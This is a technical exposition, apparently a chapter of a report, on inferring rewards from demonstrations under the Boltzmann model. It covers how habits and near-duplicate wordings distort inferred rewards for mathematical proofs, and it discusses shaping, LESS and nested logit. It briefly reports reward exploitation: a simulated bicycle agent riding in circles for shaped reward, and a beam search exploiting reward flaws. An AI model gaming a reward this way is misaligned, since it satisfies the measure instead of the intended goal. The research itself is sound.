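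### What a larger β changes

Assuming a more reliable demonstrator, with β = 10, makes the gaps in the table a tenth as large. A high enough β might make the error negligible, but the record cannot justify one value of β over another because it determines only the product of β and the reward. The main theorems on recovering rewards from Boltzmann-rational behaviour, including those in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), assume that the observer knows β.

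A larger β also shrinks the differences that the observer wants to keep. Suppose one of the 80 telescoping proofs contained a fatal error, so that the record is 79 correct telescoping proofs, 15 inductions, 5 pairings and 1 false proof. With β = 1, the inferred reward for pairing is 2.76 below that for telescoping, and the reward for the false proof is 4.37 below it. With β = 10, the gaps are 0.28 and 0.44. For any β, the gap between telescoping and pairing, which comes from the teacher's habit, is 63% as large as the gap between telescoping and the false proof, so pairing is closer to the false proof than to telescoping.

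The problem arises because β measures random departures from optimal choice, and habits are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the Boltzmann model on this ground. They argue that people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways and often solve hard problems with heuristics, which a single parameter for randomness cannot represent.

### Correct proofs that never appear

The teacher never shows the proof of the odd-number theorem that starts from the known formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, and she never writes "True, because squares are neat". Both have an observed frequency of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula ranks them equally, infinitely far below telescoping.

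A Boltzmann-rational writer gives every text some positive probability, so a careful observer would take a count of zero to mean that a text is rare, not impossible. A text with a probability of 3% would be missing from 100 classes just under 5% of the time. The observer can therefore be fairly confident that the correct proof and the nonsense each have a probability below 3%. With β = 1, this gives the same bound for both texts, a reward at least ln(0.80/0.03) ≈ 3.3 below that of telescoping.

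A language model does better than a table of frequencies, because it estimates the probability of a new text from what it has learned about similar ones. It may well give the unseen proof a higher probability than the nonsense. But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains it to imitate the teacher's wording and the methods the teacher uses most often.

### Fine-tuning as reward inference

A language model's probabilities can be turned into rewards in the same way as the teacher's frequencies. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of this argument for language models. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score for each candidate and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential formula. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the score as a *Q-value*, the immediate reward for a token plus the value of the state it leads to. They conclude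 that, under this interpretation, a language model is always optimal for some reward, if optimality includes a bonus for entropy. Like the earlier lemma about entropy bonuses, this holds even for an untrained model, so the existence of an implied reward is no evidence that the reward is good.

Rafailov and colleagues studied *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. They illustrated the implied rewards with two summaries of a post about a job interview. In one summary they had changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, and these false details stood out in the implied rewards. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative example, and the model had learned from people's comparisons of summaries, which a set of demonstrations doesn't include.

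Li and colleagues extended the argument to demonstrations. They started from IQ-Learn, an IRL algorithm that searches for Q-values and obtains the rewards from them. On the token tree, its objective is the average over the demonstrations of

R(x,y) − V(x)

so the algorithm raises the reward of each demonstrated text relative to the value of everything that a writer could produce for the same problem. With β = 1, the telescoping identity makes this difference equal to log P(y|x), which is exactly what SFT maximises. The two procedures therefore have the same solution.

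After training, each token's log-probability can serve as a reward for that token. This is useful because a correctness check gives only one number for an entire proof. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in imitating the demonstrator. Their theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward (roughly, one that curves upwards everywhere), whereas the equivalence with SFT requires no extra penalty. Even where the theorem applies, it bounds the distance to the reward that best explains the demonstrator under the Boltzmann model. For the teacher, that reward already includes the gap of 1.67.

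### Why shaping preserves the error

To justify using log-probabilities as rewards, Li and colleagues rely on a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Careless shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

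Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this with the function Φ introduced earlier, whose value Φ(s) is the potential of state s. The reward for moving from s to s′ grows by

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. Without a discount, the additions around a closed loop sum to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that the original and the shaped reward have the same optimal policies.

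For tasks that end, the theorem depends on an assumption about the final states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping changes the total reward of a sequence of N steps by

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every choice the learner makes, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the sequence ends. In Grześ's counterexample, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With no discount and a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner now prefers the worse outcome. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a sequence ends.

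This condition is important for derivations, because every finished text is a separate final state. If final potentials could vary, a designer could favour any text at all and still describe the change as shaping. The log-probabilities meet the condition. According to Li and colleagues, a fine-tuned model satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the inferred reward. Here V is the potential, and it is zero at the end of every text. The log-probabilities and r therefore have the same optimal policies.

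The reward r is inferred under the Boltzmann model and may differ from the demonstrator's actual reward. Shaping adds the same amount, −V(x), to the total reward of every derivation of a problem, so the gap between telescoping and induction stays at 1.67. The theorem guarantees only that log-probabilities are as good a reward as r, so they also favor any habits that r rewards.

The general ambiguity of IRL does not allow a better answer here either. The lemma about entropy bonuses implies that a policy leaves one value free for each state. On the token tree, with the final values fixed at zero, these free values determine only how the reward is spread over the steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* permits one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action, but this changes nothing here because adding a token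 has only one outcome. An observer can choose among the remaining rewards by a rule such as the least-squares method in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but with β = 1, every reward that fits the teacher's record still puts induction 1.67 below telescoping.

### Short texts and the half-trained baseline

Log-probabilities have another drawback as rewards. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and adding a token never raises the total. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token text scores −22.3 and a 200-token text scores −44.6. Li and colleagues point out that a learner can raise its score by stopping early, particularly in states where the end marker is the most probable next token.

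Their correction subtracts the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

A token now scores above zero if the second half of training made it more probable. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. Length alone no longer lowers a text's score.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on the same prompts with r̂ as the reward. On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained models to the fine-tuned ones 55% to 67% of the time. When the reward didn't include the half-trained baseline, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained models only 40% to 51% of the time, so further training usually made the models worse. On a separate test scored from 1 to 10, training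 with the corrected reward raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

These results show that a fine-tuned model contains a usable training signal. They provide little evidence about mathematical reasoning, because all four tests measured general instruction following. In the paper's only mathematical example, a wage calculation, Li and colleagues changed an overtime multiplier from the correct 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the altered digit. The judge's preferences could also reflect a style that GPT-4o favors rather than better content.

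The correction for length removes only part of a habit's effect on the reward. Suppose that halfway through training the model telescopes 70% of the time, uses induction 22% of the time and pairs 8% of the time, and that it ends at 80%, 15% and 5%. The corrected rewards are 0.13, −0.38 and −0.47, so the reward for telescoping is still about 0.52 higher than the reward for induction. If the model had already reached its final percentages at the halfway point, these gaps would vanish, but so would the reward for any sound reasoning it had fully learned by then.

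Li and colleagues offer a guarantee that gains under r̂ carry over to the inferred reward r. If training raises the average total of r̂ by m, the average total of r rises by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest error in the reward for any token. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, 2Hε is 10, so the guarantee is informative only when r̂ is extremely accurate.

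### When a habit expresses a preference

The inference from habit to reward is sometimes right. The teacher may telescope in 80 classes because she has compared the proofs and finds telescoping clearer. In that case the gap of 1.67 reflects a real preference, and an observer who wants clear proofs should learn it. The correctness-only reward would then misdescribe her.

To justify this interpretation, the observer needs evidence that the teacher compared the proofs. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people usually choose among a few methods they know, not among everything they could physically do. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. If they take the taxi, an observer should not conclude that they enjoy sitting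 in taxis. Similarly, a teacher who has never seen the pairing proof will not use it, whatever she would think of it.

Cundy and Filan built an IRL method that allows for such routines. It considers the combinations of single actions and longer routines that could have produced the observed behaviour. In a simulated taxi task, it remained accurate where a standard method failed. It also predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, much more accurately. The method is impractical for derivations because the computation it needs generally grows exponentially with the number of states, and the token tree has far too many states.

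The Boltzmann formula weighted by a reference policy shows what the observer would need to know. Here the reference policy, π₀(y|x), is the probability that a proof comes to the teacher's mind before she considers its merits. If she then favours higher rewards in the usual way,

P(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(βR(x,y))

Equal rewards with π₀ at 80%, 15% and 5% reproduce her record exactly, and so do an even π₀ and the rewards inferred earlier. No number of proofs can separate these explanations, because the formula depends only on the sum of ln π₀ and βR. The ordinary Boltzmann model chooses the second explanation by assuming that π₀ is even. Cundy and Filan describe a justification by Ortega and Braun that starts from the same premise. In it, a Boltzmann-rational agent starts out indifferent between its actions and uses limited energy to find out which are best, whereas a teacher with a habit already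 favors some actions at the start.

To decide the question, someone could show the teacher all three proofs before each class and ask which one explains the theorem best. The mathematicians who compared Ording's nine arguments in pairs answered a similar question. If she still picks telescoping about 80% of the time, her choices reflect a judgement and the log ratio measures its strength. If she picks each proof about a third of the time, the original record reflected which proof came to mind.

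### Pooling many demonstrators

Combining many people's proofs might cancel out habits that differ from person to person. Suppose two colleagues join the teacher. One uses telescoping, induction and pairing in 5%, 80% and 15% of classes, and the other in 15%, 5% and 80%. In the combined record, each proof appears a third of the time, so the inferred reward gaps are zero.

This works only to the extent that habits are independent. Teachers who trained with the same textbook are likely to share its preferences. Suppose one colleague's shares for telescoping, induction and pairing are 70%, 25% and 5%, and the other's are 60%, 20% and 20%. The combined record is then 70%, 20% and 10%, which puts the inferred reward for induction 1.25 below telescoping and the reward for pairing 1.95 below it. These gaps are smaller than before, but adding more teachers from the same background would only give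 a more precise estimate of their common habit.

Some theorems show that observing several demonstrators can reveal more about a reward than observing one, but they address a different ambiguity, between immediate rewards and the value of later states. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar condition on the experts' environments. These results assume that every demonstrator has the same reward and follows the Boltzmann model, so they don't prevent an observer from mistaking habit for reward.

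The same assumption implies that demonstrators with the same reward and β, working on the same token tree, should use any given proof at the same rate. If two equally accurate teachers have very different records, they must differ in taste or habit, and an observer should hesitate to infer the reward for good reasoning from either record.

### Restricting the features of the reward

An observer can also keep the reward from depending on style. Many IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as the 22 features of taxi routes that Ziebart and colleagues used. If the only feature is correctness, all correct proofs have the same reward however often the teacher uses each, and the record can affect only the weight on correctness.

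This removes the error completely when a program such as Lean can check the proofs. But it leaves little to infer, because the observer had to know what counted as correct before seeing any demonstrations. The observer can then use the teacher's proofs to estimate how reliably she is correct, but learns nothing else from them about good reasoning.

With richer features, the model can still mistake habit for reward. Suppose the telescoping, induction and pairing proofs take four, six and eight lines, and the observer includes length as a feature because rewarding brevity seems harmless. The teacher's proofs average 4.5 lines. To match that average with β = 1, the model needs a penalty of about 0.76 per line. The observer would conclude that the teacher dislikes long proofs, and would score a correct ten-line proof 4.5 points below the telescoping proof. Restricting the features works only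 if the permitted ones do not vary with the demonstrator's habits, or if the observer really wants to reward them. A language model's log-probabilities have no such restriction, since any regularity in the text can influence them.

### When the error matters

The harm from the mistaken reward depends on how it is used. A learner that maximises this reward will always prove the odd-number theorem by telescoping, and its proofs will all be correct. Any policy that is optimal for the teacher's inferred reward is also optimal for correctness on this problem, so the mistake does not harm a company that only wants one valid proof.

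Skalse gives a stricter test for uses that need more than one good policy. The user decides which rewards count as equivalent for their purpose, and a behavioural model is robust to a misspecification if the learned reward is certain to be equivalent to the true one. The Boltzmann model passes only if a demonstrator with habits behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would with some reward equivalent to the true reward. The teacher behaves like a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with rewards of ln 0.80, ln 0.15 and ln 0.05. Those rewards rank three proofs that are equally correct, so the model fails the test for anyone who needs to rank derivations.

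Further training can also strengthen the habit. If a learner maximises the log-probabilities plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, its best policy reproduces the original shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. If the weight is 0.5, the best policy squares the probabilities and rescales them, so telescoping rises from 80% to 96% and induction falls from 15% to 3%. A learner trained this way on many problems may have had little practice with induction when it meets a theorem with no sum to telescope, such as the statement that every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes.

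Searching for texts with a high inferred reward carries a similar risk. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy under their training objective, searching for the highest reward amounts to searching for the most probable text. They tested this on summaries with *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step. Keeping five partial texts instead of one improved the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign that the search was exploiting flaws in the reward. Their model had learned from preferences, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a demonstrator's habits, but it shows that a more intensive search can give worse results even when a mild search with the same reward helps.

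The danger is greatest when the inferred reward is used to rank derivations unlike those in the record. Suppose a model trained on the teacher's proofs has to choose between a false telescoping proof and a correct pairing proof. The false proof follows her usual wording except for one wrong sign, which has probability 0.02 where the right sign would have had 0.9. Its reward is therefore ln(0.9/0.02) ≈ 3.8 lower than that of her standard proof. The pairing proof's reward is 2.77 lower because of its method, and another 6.9 lower if it also contains ten unfamiliar words, each half as probable as the teacher's own choice. The false proof then has the higher inferred reward by almost 6 points.

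## Why the number of similar derivations distorts the inference

A demonstrator who favours one method misleads an observer because the Boltzmann model does not account for habit. The model can also infer the wrong reward when the demonstrator has no favourite method, because it compares whole texts and people can write out some methods in many more ways than others.

### Luce's rule and the red bus

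In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive value, and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its value divided by the total value of all available options. The Boltzmann formula is Luce's rule with exp(βR) as the value, so the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

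The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's rule fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. If the commuter values all three equally, Luce's rule gives each a probability of a third, so the car falls from 50% to 33%. According to *Debreu's choice model*, the red bus should leave the car at 50% and split the blue bus's share, giving each bus 25%.

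A variant in Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, shows how near-identical options mislead an observer, which economists call the *duplicates problem*. A traveller choosing between one bus and a train picks the bus 60% of the time. With three buses that differ only in colour, the traveller picks each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. An observer who applies Luce's rule to the second set of choices concludes that the train is worth twice as much as any bus, although the traveller prefers every bus to the train.

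A *random-utility model*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as an alternative way to describe imperfect choice, makes the problem easier to see. Each option receives a random bonus on top of its reward, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the bonuses are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices match the Boltzmann formula exactly. A copy of an option then gets its own bonus, and so another chance at the highest total. But a mood that makes the commuter want the blue bus would make the red bus just as attractive, so the two bonuses should not be independent.

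No other formula avoids the problem while keeping Luce's assumption. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restates the classical argument. Suppose there are at least three options, the odds between any two depend only on the difference d in their rewards, and a higher reward means a higher probability. Write ψ(d) for the odds. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

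ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). A model that treats near-copies differently must therefore let the odds between two options depend on the other options.

### One hundred wordings against ten

Suppose a theorem has two methods of proof. Method A has 100 wordings and method B has 10, and all 110 texts are correct and equally good. Whatever the value of β, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would use each text equally often, and so would use method A 100/110 ≈ 91% of the time. Pitis gives a similar example, in which a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one response and one different response. If all eleven are equally good, the paraphrases together receive about 91% of the probability.

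A real writer with no preference might toss a coin to pick the method and then choose a wording at random. Each A text then has probability 0.5/100 = 0.005, and each B text has probability 0.5/10 = 0.05. With β = 1, the observer infers that B texts are better by ln(0.05/0.005) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, although the true difference is zero.

If the writer does prefer method A, the observer can get the direction wrong:

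| Share of proofs using method A | Probability of each A text | Probability of each B text | Inferred reward of B minus A, comparing texts | Inferred reward of B minus A, comparing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0075 | 0.0250 | 1.20 | −1.10 |
| 91% | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0 | −2.30 |
| 95% | 0.0095 | 0.0050 | −0.64 | −2.94 |

A writer who finds A clearer and uses it three times out of four appears to prefer B. The observer would recognise the preference for A only if the writer used A more than ten times as often as B.

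The distortion comes from the value that the Boltzmann model assigns to a state. If every text has reward 1 and β = 1, starting on method A has value 1 + ln 100 ≈ 5.61, and starting on method B has value 1 + ln 10 ≈ 3.30. Pitis interprets the part above 1 as the value of still being able to choose. That makes sense for someone who may soon learn which option is better, but 90 extra ways to phrase the same proof are of little use to a writer. An observer who sees both methods used equally often can fit the record only by assigning B texts 2.30 more reward than A texts.

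As with habits, more demonstrations do not correct the error. Cundy and Filan saw this in their taxi task, where the standard method assigned the true reward a lower probability as it received more journeys.

### The cost of free choices

The same effect lowers the score of any text with many arbitrary choices. Suppose a proof has 40 places where the writer picks one of two synonyms, such as "so" or "hence", with equal probability. Each choice halves the probability of the text, so together they lower its log-probability by 40 × ln 2 ≈ 27.7, although none of them makes the proof worse.

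If a demonstrator writes a short proof with one fixed wording half the time and the 40-synonym proof the other half, an observer using β = 1 infers that every version of the longer proof has a reward 27.7 below that of the short one. In the earlier example, a wrong sign lowered the reward of a telescoping proof by about 3.8, so the synonyms produce the same reduction as about seven wrong signs. If the rewards were equal, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would write the short proof only about once in a trillion attempts.

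The loss depends on the number of free choices between synonyms, though it can look as if the demonstrator prefers brevity. Dividing the score by the number of tokens therefore does not remove the distortion. Of two 200-token proofs, one with 40 free choices loses 0.139 per token and one with 10 loses 0.035. Subtracting the log-probabilities of a half-trained model, as Li and colleagues do, works better here, because the losses cancel if that model already splits evenly between the synonyms.

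### Dividing by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction for robots that infer people's goals from their movements. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), reduces an option's probability according to how many similar options there are. For a finite list of options, it is

P(y) ∝ exp(R(y)) / Σ s(y,y′)

where s(y,y′) measures how similar two options are, and the sum includes y itself. Suppose s is 1 for two wordings of the same method and 0 for texts with different methods. The sum is then 100 for each A text and 10 for each B text. If all rewards are equal, each method receives half the probability, so an observer who uses LESS correctly concludes that the coin-tossing writer is indifferent.

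Bobu and colleagues tested the model in an online study of 80 people, excluding 3 who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. In the control group, which had one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same options plus two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and equally long. Of these, 41% went left, whereas the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly only from the Boltzmann prediction.

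This is reasonable evidence that people do not treat near-copies as separate options, but the 41% is only 15 of 37 people. The uncertainty runs from roughly 25% to 56%, which only narrowly excludes the Boltzmann prediction. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues assumed the similarities for this test instead of calculating them. They gave the left path a density of one and the right paths a density of three, which amounts to deciding in advance that the right paths were copies.

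They then tested whether LESS helps to infer rewards. In a simulated grid with two objects, demonstrators followed either LESS or the Boltzmann model, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each. Inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. LESS is therefore an improvement if people behave as it predicts, and the small user study is the main evidence that they do. In the simulations, the Boltzmann model also learned too little from paths with many similar alternatives and too much from paths with few.

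In a further experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Calculating either formula exactly would require every possible movement, so Bobu and colleagues used random samples of movements and checked whether different samples led to the same inferred reward. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10 to 100 movements, but not with larger ones. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not measure how accurate the inferred rewards were.

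### A similarity measure for derivations

Bobu and colleagues described each movement by a few numbers, such as its distance from the laptop, and let the similarity between two movements fall smoothly as their numbers diverged, at a rate set by a *bandwidth*. Each text resembles only itself if the bandwidth is very small, and all texts resemble each other equally if it is very large. In both cases the sum of similarities is the same for every text, so LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model.

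A partly wrong measure also distorts the inference. Suppose the measure correctly gives 1 for two wordings of the same method but gives 0.2 instead of 0 for texts with different methods. The sums become 102 for each A text and 30 for each B text. An observer of the coin-tossing writer then infers that B is better by 1.08, so nearly half of the original error remains.

A useful similarity measure for derivations would have to be close to 1 for rewordings and close to 0 for different methods. Counting shared words does not work, because two telescoping proofs in different notation may share few words, while a false proof with one wrong sign shares almost all its words with a correct one.

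*Embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers, are a more flexible choice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) used them in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a trainer fits a reward to people's comparisons of answers. They proved that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. This happens when one score per answer has to summarise judges with different tastes, because the ranking then follows each answer's average win rate, which depends on the other answers in the set. If all judges shared one reward and followed the Boltzmann formula, enough comparisons would still recover that reward.

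Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When near-copies were added, the standard method gave its highest reward to art instead of romance, while the weighted method's rewards changed little.

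Their proof that the weighting works assumes that a judge's reward changes only gradually as a text changes. This is plausible for descriptions of Paris, where replacing an adjective with a synonym barely affects the reward. But in a proof, changing a plus to a minus can reduce the correctness-only reward from 1 to 0. A similarity measure that rated the two versions as nearly identical would violate the assumption, so a measure for derivations also has to detect errors.

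### Nested choice

Economists often deal with duplicates by dividing options into groups, or *nests*. In the *nested logit* model, a person chooses a nest and then an option within it. Suppose each nest is a method, and nest k has its own rationality parameter βₖ. Its value is

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) × ln Σ exp(βₖR(y))

with the sum over the texts in the nest. The person picks a method with probability proportional to exp(μVₖ), where μ controls how strongly these values affect the choice, and then picks a text by the Boltzmann formula with βₖ. If μ equals βₖ for every nest, the model is the same as the ordinary Boltzmann model.

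With the coin-tossing writer and the same βₖ for both methods, the observer now infers that B is better by ln 10/βₖ. For βₖ = 10, that is 0.23 instead of 2.30. The model can also recover at least the direction of a real preference. If the writer uses A 75% of the time, with μ = 1 and βₖ = 10, the inferred reward is higher for A by about 1.10 − 0.23 = 0.87.

These results depend on how the observer groups the proofs into nests. Suppose a demonstrator proves the odd-number theorem by induction, telescoping and pairing equally often, and the observer uses μ = 1 and a very large βₖ. If each proof has its own nest, the inferred rewards are equal. If the observer puts induction and telescoping in one nest, because both rely on the difference between neighbouring squares, that nest appears two-thirds of the time and pairing one-third. The inferred reward for pairing is then lower by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.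 If all three proofs share a nest, the observer can't tell from the frequencies which method the demonstrator prefers. Pitis recommends nests for training from human feedback but calls this an open direction because he knew of no one who had developed it.

Some derivations also belong in more than one group, such as a telescoping proof that uses induction to justify the cancellation. Gul and colleagues allow for this with a model in which a person chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. In their example, one airline flies to two equally attractive destinations, and two other airlines fly to one each. The first airline gets 3/4 of the choices against either rival alone and 1/2 against both, whereas Luce's rule would predict 3/5 against both. Allowing groups to overlap helps only if the attributes are the ones that matter to the traveller.

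### Grouping texts by meaning

Software can form the groups automatically. One application is *semantic entropy*, which measures how uncertain a language model is about what to say rather than how to say it. To calculate it, one usually samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals. For the coin-tossing writer, the entropy is 4.15 if every text is its own group, 0.69 if each method is a group, and 0 if all proofs of the theorem form one group. For derivations, "the same meaning" could refer to any of these groupings.

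For problems with a definite answer, the simplest way to group derivations is by their final answers. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a training method that rewards each attempt by the share of attempts that reach an equivalent answer. Grouping by answer ignores differences in wording, but also differences in method. All 110 correct proofs would be in one group, along with any invalid argument that arrives at the same formula.

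*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups solutions by method instead. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong together even if one shows more steps, while factorising into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different method. A language model sorts all the attempts at a problem into these groups. Hu and colleagues then divide each attempt's training weight by fᵅ, where f is the size of its group and α is between 0 and 1. If six correct attempts use telescoping and two use pairing, α = 1 gives both methods the same total weight, while α = 0 gives telescoping three times as much. They do this to keep a model from losing its rarer methods during training, not to infer a demonstrator's reward, but dividing by group size corrects for duplicates in the same way as LESS.

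The instructions to the sorting model determine what counts as a duplicate. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues tell it to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are "completely distinct", and to write down its own criteria before it begins, so it could group induction with telescoping for one theorem and separate them for another. For physics, they tell it not to count a different choice of coordinates as a different method, although a well-chosen coordinate system can be the main idea of a solution. They acknowledge that what counts as a high-level strategy depends on the task and that the model may sort some solutions wrongly.

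An observer could try to learn the groups from the demonstrator. Gul and colleagues define two options as duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options, so whether two texts are duplicates depends on the person choosing. An observer could test the coin-tossing writer by forbidding half the wordings of method A and checking whether she still uses A half the time. If she does, she treats the wordings as one option. But a collection of finished solutions contains only what she wrote when every wording was available, so even a very large one cannot replace this experiment.

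## What happens when reasoning rewards are learned from demonstrations

The telescoping teacher and the coin-tossing writer are invented examples. They show that a Boltzmann observer can mistake style for reward, but not how much this matters in practice. Researchers have looked for such errors in simulations, where they know the demonstrator's true reward, and have also trained language models on rewards inferred from worked solutions.

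### Which errors in the demonstrator model do harm

Skalse doubts that any behavioural model will ever be free of misspecification, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The important question is therefore whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be practically insurmountable. In a thesis that draws on papers written with Alessandro Abate, Skalse proves necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. These conditions concern the models, so they apply to every algorithm that uses those models.

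For a single problem, an observer who assumes perfect choice must conclude that every text the demonstrator writes has the highest available reward. This correctly gives equal rewards to the teacher's 80 telescoping proofs, 15 inductions and 5 pairings. But if one of the 80 contains a fatal error, the observer has to rank that false proof level with the correct ones. The Boltzmann model puts the false proof at the bottom, but it also wrongly ranks pairing below telescoping, because the teacher uses pairing less often. Most people who write worked solutions have habitual methods and make mistakes, so either model can assign their solutions the wrong rewards.

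A small departure from the Boltzmann model can also greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator would write a certain correct proof once in 1,000 attempts if she followed the model, but habit reduces this to once in 100,000. Her behaviour changes in fewer than one text in 1,000, which few observers would notice. With β = 1, the inferred reward for that proof nevertheless falls by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and it falls without limit as the proof becomes rarer. The error hardly affects predictions of what she will write next, but it does affect any use of the reward to judge unusual proofs.

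### Simulated demonstrators with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of a wrong demonstrator model by simulation. With real people, they would have known neither the true rewards nor which biases were at work. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect decision-maker:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′|s,a) × (r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

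The sum runs over the states s′ that action a might lead to. Each simulated bias changes one part of the equation. A Boltzmann-rational agent replaces the maximum with a softened maximum, an optimist inflates the probabilities of good outcomes, a loss-averse agent distorts the rewards, and a short-sighted agent looks only a few steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues let these agents act in 20 random worlds with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. An observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward. They measured the observer's accuracy by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the observer gave to the true reward. A lower loss is better.

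When the observer knew which bias the agent had, biased choices often revealed the reward better than perfect choices did. This happened in at least one setting for every type of bias except loss aversion. To see why, suppose option A is better than option B by 1, 2 or 3, and the observer has to find out which. A perfect agent picks A every time in all three cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the observer can infer the size of the gap from how often the agent picks A.

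A simulated driving task with four possible rewards gave a similar result. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for assigning the four rewards equal probability. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on the reward. The observer's log loss for this driver was 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about one half.

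The advantage disappeared when the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10. Chan and colleagues found that this mistake worsened the observer's inferences far more than changing the agent's bias did when the observer's model was correct. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward is not much larger.

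### Whether a habit of style counts as a bias

These simulations include nothing like the teacher's habit. Several of the biases have no effect on writing. Optimism and the illusion of control distort the probabilities of an action's outcomes, but adding a token has only one outcome. A bias that distorts rewards still gives equal rewards equal values. Heavier discounting favours shorter texts, so it could imitate a taste for brevity, but it would not make a writer prefer one of two equally long proofs.

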